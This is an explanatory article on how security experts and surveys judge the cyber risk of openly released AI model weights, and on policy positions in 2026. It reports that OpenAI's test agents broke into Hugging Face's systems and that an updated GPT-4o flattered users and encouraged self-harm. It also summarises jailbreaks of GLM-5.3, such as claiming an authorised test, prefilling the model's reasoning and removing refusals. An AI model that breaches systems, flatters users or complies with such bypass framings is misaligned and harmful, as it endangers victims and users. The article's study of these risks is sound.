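# What security experts think about cyber misuse of openly released AI models

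## What open release means and why it matters for cyberattacks

A company that builds a large AI model can keep it on its own servers and sell access, or release it openly by publishing its weights so that anyone can download a copy. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Recent models can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Computer security experts, AI developers and governments disagree about whether publishing the weights of such models makes cyberattacks seriously worse, and about what to do if it does.

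### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

People can use a closed model only through its developer's online service, which runs the model on the developer's machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and modify the model themselves. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper that some companies let customers take home, while others control every interaction customers have with it.

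An open-source developer publishes a model's weights, along with the code and data used to train it, under a licence that lets others use and change them with few conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the *International AI Safety Report* with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, point out that most publicly available models do not meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code. Closed models also vary in how much access they allow. Google has kept its Flamingo model entirely private, while OpenAI lets customers adapt GPT-5 to their own needs without giving them the weights.

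People use the terms "open-source" and "open-weight" loosely. One example is Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Its licence requires any large business that sells access to AI models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot's materials consistently call the model "open weight", but *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) presents it as open-source. Much of what people say about "open-source AI" and hacking concerns models that are only open-weight.

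Downloading a model is also easier than running it. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can load, so many users will go through a hosting company instead. Willison found seven offering K3 as soon as the weights were released. A group with enough money can still buy or rent the hardware and run the model itself, and then no AI company sees the group's prompts.

### What a developer gives up

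The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts. It can also use filters to block harmful requests or answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that none of these controls works reliably once a model's weights are published, because each copy runs on somebody else's machine. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

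Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it or taken back the copies people had already downloaded.

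Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for others to download, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, though motivated people can find a copy elsewhere. Users sometimes get closed models to give help that their developers meant them to refuse, but these developers, unlike developers of open models, can notice the trick, fix the weakness for every user and ban the account.

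Developers and users accept these losses because openness has benefits. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, groups can build on a model they could not afford to train, and a hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to an outside company.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it had used a new model to find thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD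 just by connecting to it.

The OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day until Anthropic reported it and the maintainers patched it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, and the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair it. The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that is public or already has a fix but remains on machines that lack the update. N-days can be easier for attackers than zero-days, because attackers can compare the old code with the patched code to find the problem. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and reaching users.

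Finding zero-days used to take rare skill, but Anthropic argues that AI has sharply cut the cost and expertise needed to find them and write exploits for them. Another of its examples is a flaw that had been in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, but the maintainers have patched these flaws, so outsiders can inspect them.

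Crashing a program is only a modest gain for an attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University that divides exploit writing into increasingly difficult steps. The model must first get the flawed code to run and then make the program crash. Next, it must read and write parts of the computer's memory that should be out of reach, and then take control of the order in which the program carries out its instructions. The final step is to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the outcome attackers most want.

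### From a flaw to damage

Even a perfect exploit is only part of an attack. Attackers usually begin by choosing a target and learning what software it runs. They then look for a way in, which could equally be a vulnerability, a stolen password or an employee who falls for a deceptive email. Once inside, they typically control one unimportant machine with limited rights. They have to gain more rights and move through the network to reach what they want, while keeping their access and avoiding notice. They steal data, lock files for ransom or destroy systems only at the end. Anthropic found that its model gained more rights on a machine by combining several vulnerabilities in Linux, the software that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control.

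Attackers still have a lot of work to do after they break into a network. Testers measure how well a model can do this work with a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete a long attack. The range that UK AISI and CAISI used has 32 steps across about 20 machines, starts after the attacker has gained a foothold, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier to attack than a well-guarded company.

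In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged AI systems particularly good at discovering vulnerabilities and writing malicious code but unreliable over long sequences of steps, and they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out entirely on its own. Within months that judgement was out of date, because agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Those agents ran on OpenAI's models rather than on weights downloaded from elsewhere, so the incident is better evidence of what AI can do than of what open release adds.

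Open release matters most in the early stages of an attack, when the attacker can search a program for flaws and develop an exploit without touching the victim's network. The developer of a closed model may notice this work, but no developer is monitoring a model the attacker has downloaded, so the first sign of the attack comes when the exploit reaches a target. Later stages leave traces on the victim's systems whichever model the attacker uses.

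### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about open release often mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether the use of AI in cyberattacks is a serious problem, whether publishing weights makes it worse, and whether governments or developers should restrict publication.

The overall threat from AI-assisted cyberattacks depends on how attackers use all AI models, open and closed. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI, but could not establish that it had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded attacks may also reflect better detection. The risk from publishing a model's weights is the harm this adds beyond what the same attackers could do anyway with closed services, older open models, ordinary hacking tools or their own skill. Researchers call this added harm marginal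 risk, and it can be small even when the overall threat is serious. The case for restricting open release also depends on other factors, such as whether a rule would achieve anything while developers in other countries keep publishing weights, and what defenders would lose.

An expert can therefore believe that AI-assisted hacking is dangerous and that public weights help attackers, yet still oppose a ban because it would deprive domestic defenders of open models while foreign ones kept arriving. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, took roughly this position in a July 2026 letter. CBS News reported that they conceded that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks" and urged policymakers not to prohibit them. They qualified the point about attackers by arguing that openness also helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. Some of the companies have a commercial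 stake in open models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter and days later disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

Someone can just as coherently be unsure about the second question and still favour restriction. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a government that waits for proof of harm may get that proof too late to act on it.

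### What the US government concluded in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, examined the second and third questions after President Biden ordered a study of open weights in October 2023. It gathered 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* on 30 July 2024. The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

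NTIA was equally cautious about hacking. In its *Public Safety* chapter, it called the marginal cyber risk of open weights unclear and thought the risk was likely to vary with the type of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. Hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and some, such as the break-in toolkit Metasploit, were free. Attackers with methods that already worked might not bother to rebuild them around AI. The agency expected open models to help attackers most in the near term with phishing and other deception. It also credited the models with helping defenders, who could run them on sensitive data in-house.

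NTIA proposed monitoring open models instead of restricting them. Its *Recommendations* asked the government to track how long open models took to match new abilities in closed ones, a period it called the "policymaking runway". Restrictions would work best before an ability appeared in an open model, because it might be impossible to remove afterwards. NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this approach, which was that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

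These conclusions date from 2024, when the open model that NTIA linked to hacking was Meta's Llama 2, which NTIA thought might have helped attackers steal login details. Two years later, CAISI (2026), the American organization in the pair that tested Kimi K3, found that a new Chinese open-weight model had cyber abilities on a par with those of a closed model that Anthropic had released only about four months earlier.

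### The releases of 2026

Four releases of 2026 run through the current dispute:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that found the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. It gave access to selected companies and maintainers of critical software and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.
- 16 June: Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly named Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.
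- 16 July: Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service, and on 27 July it published the weights.
- 14 August: Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

The last of these prompted disagreement. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai argued that a world with open attack surfaces also needs "an open shield", but acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication. Three days later, OpenAI president Greg Brockman warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the best available would speed up threats. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* countered that people might be more alarmed than the danger warranted, because Kimi K3 had been far behind the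 best closed models at writing exploits.

Those who have taken sides hold four main positions:

- Developers should limit or delay the open release of the models most capable at hacking, because nobody can take the weights back.
- The threat is serious, but such models will spread whatever any one company or country decides, so the effort should go into defence.
- Defenders need open models of their own, which they can adapt, run in private and use for security work that closed services refuse.
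- The danger is overstated, because attackers already have methods that work and skill in tests does not readily turn into damage.

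## What surveys and expert panels show

There is no known poll of security professionals specifically on open release, so the share who hold each of these four positions is unknown. The available evidence is indirect. In two studies published in 2026, researchers asked experts about AI and cyberattacks in general, and several companies have polled security staff about the AI tools they use at work.

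### The survey of national security practitioners

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, invited 350 people to answer a long questionnaire about AI and national security, and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST recruited people through its professional networks and participants' suggestions (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Everyone was based in the United States, and 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, supported the project. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that the sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue.

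Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that 57% of respondents said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, and that more than eight in ten thought AI would very likely improve every defensive ability IST asked about. The article did not mention that both figures come from an optional cybersecurity section that only 42 people answered. The 57% were about 24 people, and the eight in ten about 34. Even a random sample of 42 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so a result of 57% could come from a profession in which most people disagreed. IST's sample was not random, which adds an error that can't be calculated. The article also presented AI's effect on the balance between attackers and defenders as something already happening, while IST had reported what respondents expected.

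Security specialists may have been a minority even among the 42, whom IST describes as "mostly cybersecurity experts". Only 16% of all the survey's respondents, or about 18 people, listed cybersecurity as an area of expertise, even though they could choose more than one area. Some of the others may have had relevant experience that they didn't count as a main field. Still, the 57% is better evidence of what Washington's national security community thinks than of what network defenders think.

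The cybersecurity section also covered capabilities, risks and regulation:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| What today's AI agents can do | 92% said they can find software vulnerabilities on their own faster than experts; 82% said they match human experts on specific cyber tasks |
| Most serious risk | 52% rated AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "critical"; 35% said the same of AI-assisted deception of employees and users |
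| Biggest challenges (choice of three) | Speed of attacks, 70%; a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled attackers, 68%; volume of attacks, 57% |
| Effect on defence | 88% expected significant or transformational gains |
| Regulation of AI cyber risks | 93% wanted some standard, but they split between a mix of federal and sector rules (36%), sector rules alone (31%) and mandatory federal rules for every sector (26%) |

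Experts can expect attackers to gain an advantage and still expect defences to improve. IST asked about defensive improvements over the next five years, while the expected advantage for attackers was near-term. In written comments explaining why defence would lag, several respondents said the difficulty was deploying better tools across thousands of organisations. One warned that AI would help well-funded companies first while making crime cheaper for everybody.

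None of IST's findings concerns open release. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, but in connection with Russian propaganda that had entered its training data. A respondent who expects AI to favour attackers might think closed models are enough to give them the advantage. Another might expect defenders to keep the advantage unless somebody publishes the weights of a very capable model. The 93% who want a standard did not say whether it should cover publishing model weights, and IST's options concerned which body should set the rules.

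The concern about less-skilled attackers, which 68% shared, is the most relevant to the dispute over open release, because these attackers lose the most when a developer closes their accounts. Some respondents also listed theft of model weights among the dangers of poor security. Anyone who fears stolen weights presumably thinks some models are too dangerous to circulate freely, but they may mean only the two or three most capable models.

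IST stopped collecting answers on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI published its account of the break-in at Hugging Face and twelve days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Respondents could have heard about Claude Mythos Preview, but few will have seen an open-weight model with comparable cyber skills.

Question wording and answer order may also have shaped some responses. IST paraphrases its questions instead of printing them in full, and it showed everyone the possible answers in the same order, which can favour options near the top. Of all 111 respondents, 72% placed "adversarial misuse" among the three greatest AI threats to the United States. IST's example of such misuse was "AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons", so respondents worried only about engineered diseases and those worried only about hacking would have chosen the same answer.

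### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a larger and more international group. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025. Participants needed two years of relevant work on AI or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. About 45% of those who gave an employer worked at universities, and only 5% worked for governments.

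The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, including "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of infrastructure across a continent.

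Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks averaged 21.0% (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

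The 21% is for a category that covers chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as hacking. An expert who feared an AI-designed pandemic but thought cyberattacks would remain a nuisance could have given a very high number. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a separate estimate for cyberattacks, and one cannot be calculated from their figures. A much smaller panel, of nine experts, has since looked at cyber risk specifically.

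The 21% is also an average, which can hide wide disagreement. The average would be 21% if everyone on a panel of 100 answered 21%, or if 21 people were certain of catastrophe and the other 79 gave it no chance. The paper reports that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. Its confidence interval shows roughly how far the average might have moved with a different group of similar experts, but not how widely individual answers ranged or whether the experts were right.

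Another difficulty is that experts may have interpreted the threshold of $100 billion in losses differently. The pilot questionnaire set it at $10 billion, but it was raised because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. One expert still thought it was too low, apparently spreading the $100 billion over the five years and arguing that cyberattacks using AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. On that reading, existing crime makes a catastrophe almost certain. Other experts may have counted only new harm, or imagined a single disaster. An estimate that includes existing crime measures the overall threat from AI-assisted attacks and has little to do with marginal risk.

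The drop from 21% to 12% shows only that these experts thought affordable action of some kind would help, not that restrictions in particular would work. The survey described the measures vaguely to avoid steering answers with detailed scenarios, so one expert could have imagined limits on publishing weights while another imagined better software updates or international treaties. Risks with high starting figures also had more room to fall.

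#### Who was on the panel

The study does not say how many computer security specialists took part. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and 84 of the 272 claimed expertise in the category that included cyberattacks. Some of those 84 must have known about cyberattacks, but others could have come from biosecurity or the study of autonomous weapons. The study also reports that 103 experts claimed knowledge of "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", but that category is about weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as attacks that steal a chatbot's data. A person can understand those well without having defended other computer networks. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent, so adding the figures would not give a reliable total.

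Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be biased toward alarm. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and these experts rated only the subjects closest to their own work. Earlier research has found that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people who have forecast accurately in the past. The researchers say their figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, so the two could still differ by up to tenfold.

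A study's definition of catastrophe can affect its results as much as its choice of respondents. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, and at least one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths. IST asked about ten million deaths from any AI cause before 2050, and only 26% of those who answered put the probability at 10% or more. Although the IST question covered a longer period and every kind of AI disaster, most respondents gave lower figures than the Delphi average for weapons and cyberattacks alone. National security officials may be less worried than AI-risk researchers. Or the difference may come entirely from the definitions, since the Delphi study counted a large enough financial loss as a catastrophe and IST counted only deaths.

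The two studies are not wholly independent either. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of the IST report, also co-authored the Delphi study, as did Stephen Casper, who has written about managing the risks of open-weight models. Many of the Delphi study's co-authors sat on its expert panel. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and two people among 272 would barely change an average, but it makes agreement between the two studies slightly weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

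The panel did not vote on open release. It gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures taken by developers, such as filtering requests and keeping weights secure, could reduce many risks at once, and that for the most severe harms, later action would be too late. Open release rules out both measures, so this argument tends to support keeping the most dangerous models closed. However, it is their own interpretation, and the panel never considered it.

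### What security staff have told pollsters

Most surveys of security professionals about AI come from companies that sell security products or training. Bitdefender, which makes security software, surveyed more than 1,200 professionals in six countries for its 2026 report. According to SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches*, 45% named their organisations' own AI systems as a leading concern, and 44% named cloud services. The SANS Institute, a training company, found that the share of practitioners actively using AI in security work had risen from 50% to 78% in a year. According to WICPA's *Survey* (2026), 63% of practitioners had also seen significant failures when using AI to detect and respond to threats, up from 45% in 2025.

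Other surveys had similar answers. Cyware, a security software company, polled more than 100 people at RSAC, a large annual security conference. HostingAdvice's *Cybersecurity Teams Want AI Tools, But Human Oversight Rules Are Lagging* reports that 77% of them wanted AI security tools that keep a human involved, while 32% already had clear rules for using such tools. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a February 2026 survey by Darktrace, another security company, in which 96% of more than 1,500 security leaders agreed that AI makes defenders faster.

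These polls are useful for learning how security teams are coping with AI, but they cover only the respondent's own organisation. A respondent who worries most about employees pasting secrets into a chatbot has not said whether a ransomware gang gains much from downloading Kimi K3. The companies that pay for the polls also have an interest in demand for their products.

A direct poll would need quite specific questions. Many people who oppose any restriction would still answer yes to "Are open-weight AI models a security risk?" A better questionnaire would separate the question of whether a release adds to what attackers can already do from the question of whether governments should prevent the release. It would also specify a level of capability, since a person could be relaxed about the open models of 2024 and alarmed by one that writes working exploits. The pollster would need to draw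 respondents from something like a professional body's membership list and record the date, because a major release may change opinions.

### What letters and quotations can show

Without such a poll, people tend to count signatures or quote prominent experts. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) lists CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which all sell security products, among the first signatories of the July letter against restricting open weights. Some of the biggest security companies therefore appear to oppose restrictions. But executives decide whether a company signs, and its analysts may disagree.

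Letters also don't show what share of experts agree with them, because organisers publish the signatories' names but nobody counts the people who read the text and decided not to sign. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a different letter, published in the summer of 2026, which warned that AI development could outrun people's ability to control it. That many signatures show that the worry is common enough to take seriously, but not whether most of the signatories' colleagues share it. The letter was also about the pace of AI development rather than cyber misuse specifically. A signature is still stronger evidence than an anonymous survey answer in one respect, because the signatory has publicly accepted a particular text and can be held to it.

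Quotations in the press are weaker evidence of what the profession thinks, because a reporter writing a short article needs sources who will say something clear. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Axios carried the company's defence of openness and a warning from OpenAI's president. Z.ai was about to publish a model, and OpenAI sells access to closed ones. Many security experts would probably say that the risk depends on the model, the target's defences and what the attacker could already do, but that answer is hard to fit into a headline.

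Researchers also select the comments they publish alongside surveys. IST used AI language models to help find themes in its written answers, and its researchers then read the full answers and chose quotations to illustrate the themes. Saeri and colleagues picked three to five comments for each risk, looking for ones that were typical, distinct, concrete and clearly written. Comments chosen this way are good evidence of how people reason, but not of how many people reason that way.

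### How security specialists and AI specialists talk about the same events

People who follow the dispute have noticed that AI experts and security experts discuss it differently. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, recorded a podcast about the dispute with Florian Brand, who evaluates AI models. The questions listed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 25 October 2026) include why cyber experts "discuss recent events so differently than AI experts" and whether the two hosts had been wrong about the risks of open-weight models and cybersecurity. The notes link to an earlier post in which Lambert argued that an open-weight version of Mythos would have been fine. They also link to an essay called "The internet's Wuhan moment" and, under the label "hasn't caused a disaster yet", to an update on trouble with PHP, a programming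 language that many websites run on.

Neither IST nor Saeri and colleagues asked both professions about the same event, so the professions can only be compared by what respondents wrote about AI-assisted attacks in general. This comparison is rough because all the comments are anonymous, many of IST's respondents were policy people, and some of the Delphi experts may have been security specialists.

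In IST's cybersecurity section, respondents mostly described the danger as a faster and cheaper version of an old problem. One did not expect AI to "break security" but thought it would be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations". Others pointed to poor habits such as neglected updates, and thought that small operators of water, rural power and town services were most at risk because they cannot afford good protection. This focus on who would be exposed did not reflect doubt about the technology, since nine in ten respondents in the section believed that AI agents could already find vulnerabilities faster than experts.

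The Delphi panel's comments are more about where AI capabilities are heading. One expert noted that AI agents were completing longer and longer tasks, and predicted that by 2030 they would be able to independently solve any digital security problem that can be solved today. This expert thought organisations with enough money to expand their defences at the same pace would have some chance, but ordinary people would have none. In another comment, a panelist compared future AI cyberattacks to earthquakes, which a society cannot stop but can learn to recover from.

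The two groups agree more than their tone suggests. A Delphi expert who had followed red-team tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, reported that AI was making it easier for criminals and fraudsters to get started. In IST's cybersecurity group, 68% put this lower barrier to entry among their three biggest challenges.

The difference in emphasis affects how much a new open model seems to add. If attackers are held back by a lack of skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, publishing a model that has the skill removes the obstacle for everyone who can run it. If attackers already have more unprotected targets than they can deal with, another capable model may change little. But the belief that most organisations are badly protected can also support the opposite conclusion, because an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into a water company that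 hasn't updated its software in years. An open model that is several months behind the best could be enough.

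## The case for limiting or delaying open release

People who want to limit or delay open release start from the idea that most attackers lack skill. Many people would like to break into a bank, but few can find an unknown flaw in a web browser and turn it into a working exploit. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it claimed that AI models could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (quoted by longform.social). Someone with access to such a model would no longer need to be an expert or hire one.

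Anthropic later tested this on Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher gave a smaller version of the model public information about two known flaws, one of them in the Chrome browser. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours. The researcher spent 20 minutes on it, and the run cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. In another experiment, the full-size model worked for a day, with less than an hour of human attention, and built an exploit from previously unknown browser flaws. The people running these experiments were professionals who could presumably choose a promising target and tell whether an exploit worked, so the results are better evidence of how much time a model saves experts than of what a beginner could do with it.

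Attackers could open fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping them, Joshua Saxe wrote in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a blog post from June 2026, but the provider kept logs. If somebody discovered the attack later, those logs could reveal the attackers' methods, goals and targets. Saxe, a security researcher who has long worked on using machine learning against malware, thinks this risk helped to deter attackers from using AI agents seriously. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because a group could run the model in private on eight high-end Nvidia chips.

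Users can also strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, which Cappos, the New York University professor, told CBS News makes the safeguards "effectively meaningless". Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, which sells protection for AI systems, said every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, one altered to stop refusing requests. A search for that word on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models.

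*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Telling the model that a malicious request was part of an authorised security test worked 64% of the time. Writing the opening of the model's reasoning for it raised the figure to 92%, and an abliterated copy, altered to remove refusals, complied every time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

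Supporters of limiting or delaying open release argue that developers must decide whether to hold a model back before they publish its weights, because they can't recall them afterward. Supporters don't expect this to keep cyber capabilities scarce permanently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. A delay can give defenders a few months with stronger tools than attackers have, so the argument works only if defenders can find and repair flaws in that time.

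### What its supporters ask for

Dario Amodei agrees with most of these steps but does not want a ban. On 27 July 2026 Anthropic published his response to reports that some US officials were considering stopping American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He argued that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also argued that it would shield American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his aim.

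Amodei asked for three other measures:

- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of a stronger one and so needs far less computing power.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

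Only the testing deals directly with hacking. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks that danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. Misuse is his second concern. A mandatory test matters only if a developer that fails it has to change the model or delay its release. Since anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, a tester would have to judge it largely by what it can do without them. Amodei can consistently oppose a ban on all open models and support a rule that would keep a few of them closed. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* reported that in August the White House was planning something similar, extending its AI framework to open-weight models once they matched Mythos at hacking.

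Amodei also rejected the claim, made in the July industry letter, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave an example from biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. Software makers can sometimes fix a flaw and send users the update within days, so whether broad access favours defenders against hacking depends on how often that happens.

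In *The Defender's Window*, the August post where he warned about GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman said open-weight models were only a few months behind the best closed ones at hacking. OpenAI had been giving its strongest cyber abilities only to defenders it trusted, and its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced more levels of access for approved organisations. Brockman advised companies to protect themselves by giving their security teams an AI agent, scanning their own systems immediately and working through the flaws they already knew about.

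He did not ask anyone to stop publishing weights. OpenAI signed the July letter, and Brockman told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). His warning supports the first steps of the argument but not a legal limit.

Brockman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its own models could do, as its agents' break-in at Hugging Face had shown. This is a problem for anyone who wants to base release decisions on testing, because a developer with full access to its own models had misjudged them. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, OpenAI had at the end of July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its work to other teams.

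Amodei and Brockman are not security specialists. They run AI companies that sell access to closed models, and OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. Fasano and colleagues do hands-on security testing, but Anthropic employs them. Cappos is a specialist with no obvious commercial stake, though CBS News quoted him on why safeguards fail, not on whether to restrict release. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same test. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that safeguards matter as much as capability. The independent sources mainly support the claim that safeguards can be removed, while the concrete proposals come from companies.

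### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Because Mythos Preview is closed, the programme can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights, but it does give a good idea of how much software gets repaired when defenders have a powerful tool before attackers do.

About 50 organisations had access at first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks among them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water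 and healthcare. For most of the new organisations, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic chose these examples, and outsiders can't check the total. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger never includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their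 own products.

The ledger covers open-source software. Anthropic scans the software itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the ledger since the start. The table combines his counts for September and November with May figures from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

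| Date (2026) | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,298 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,083 | 217 |

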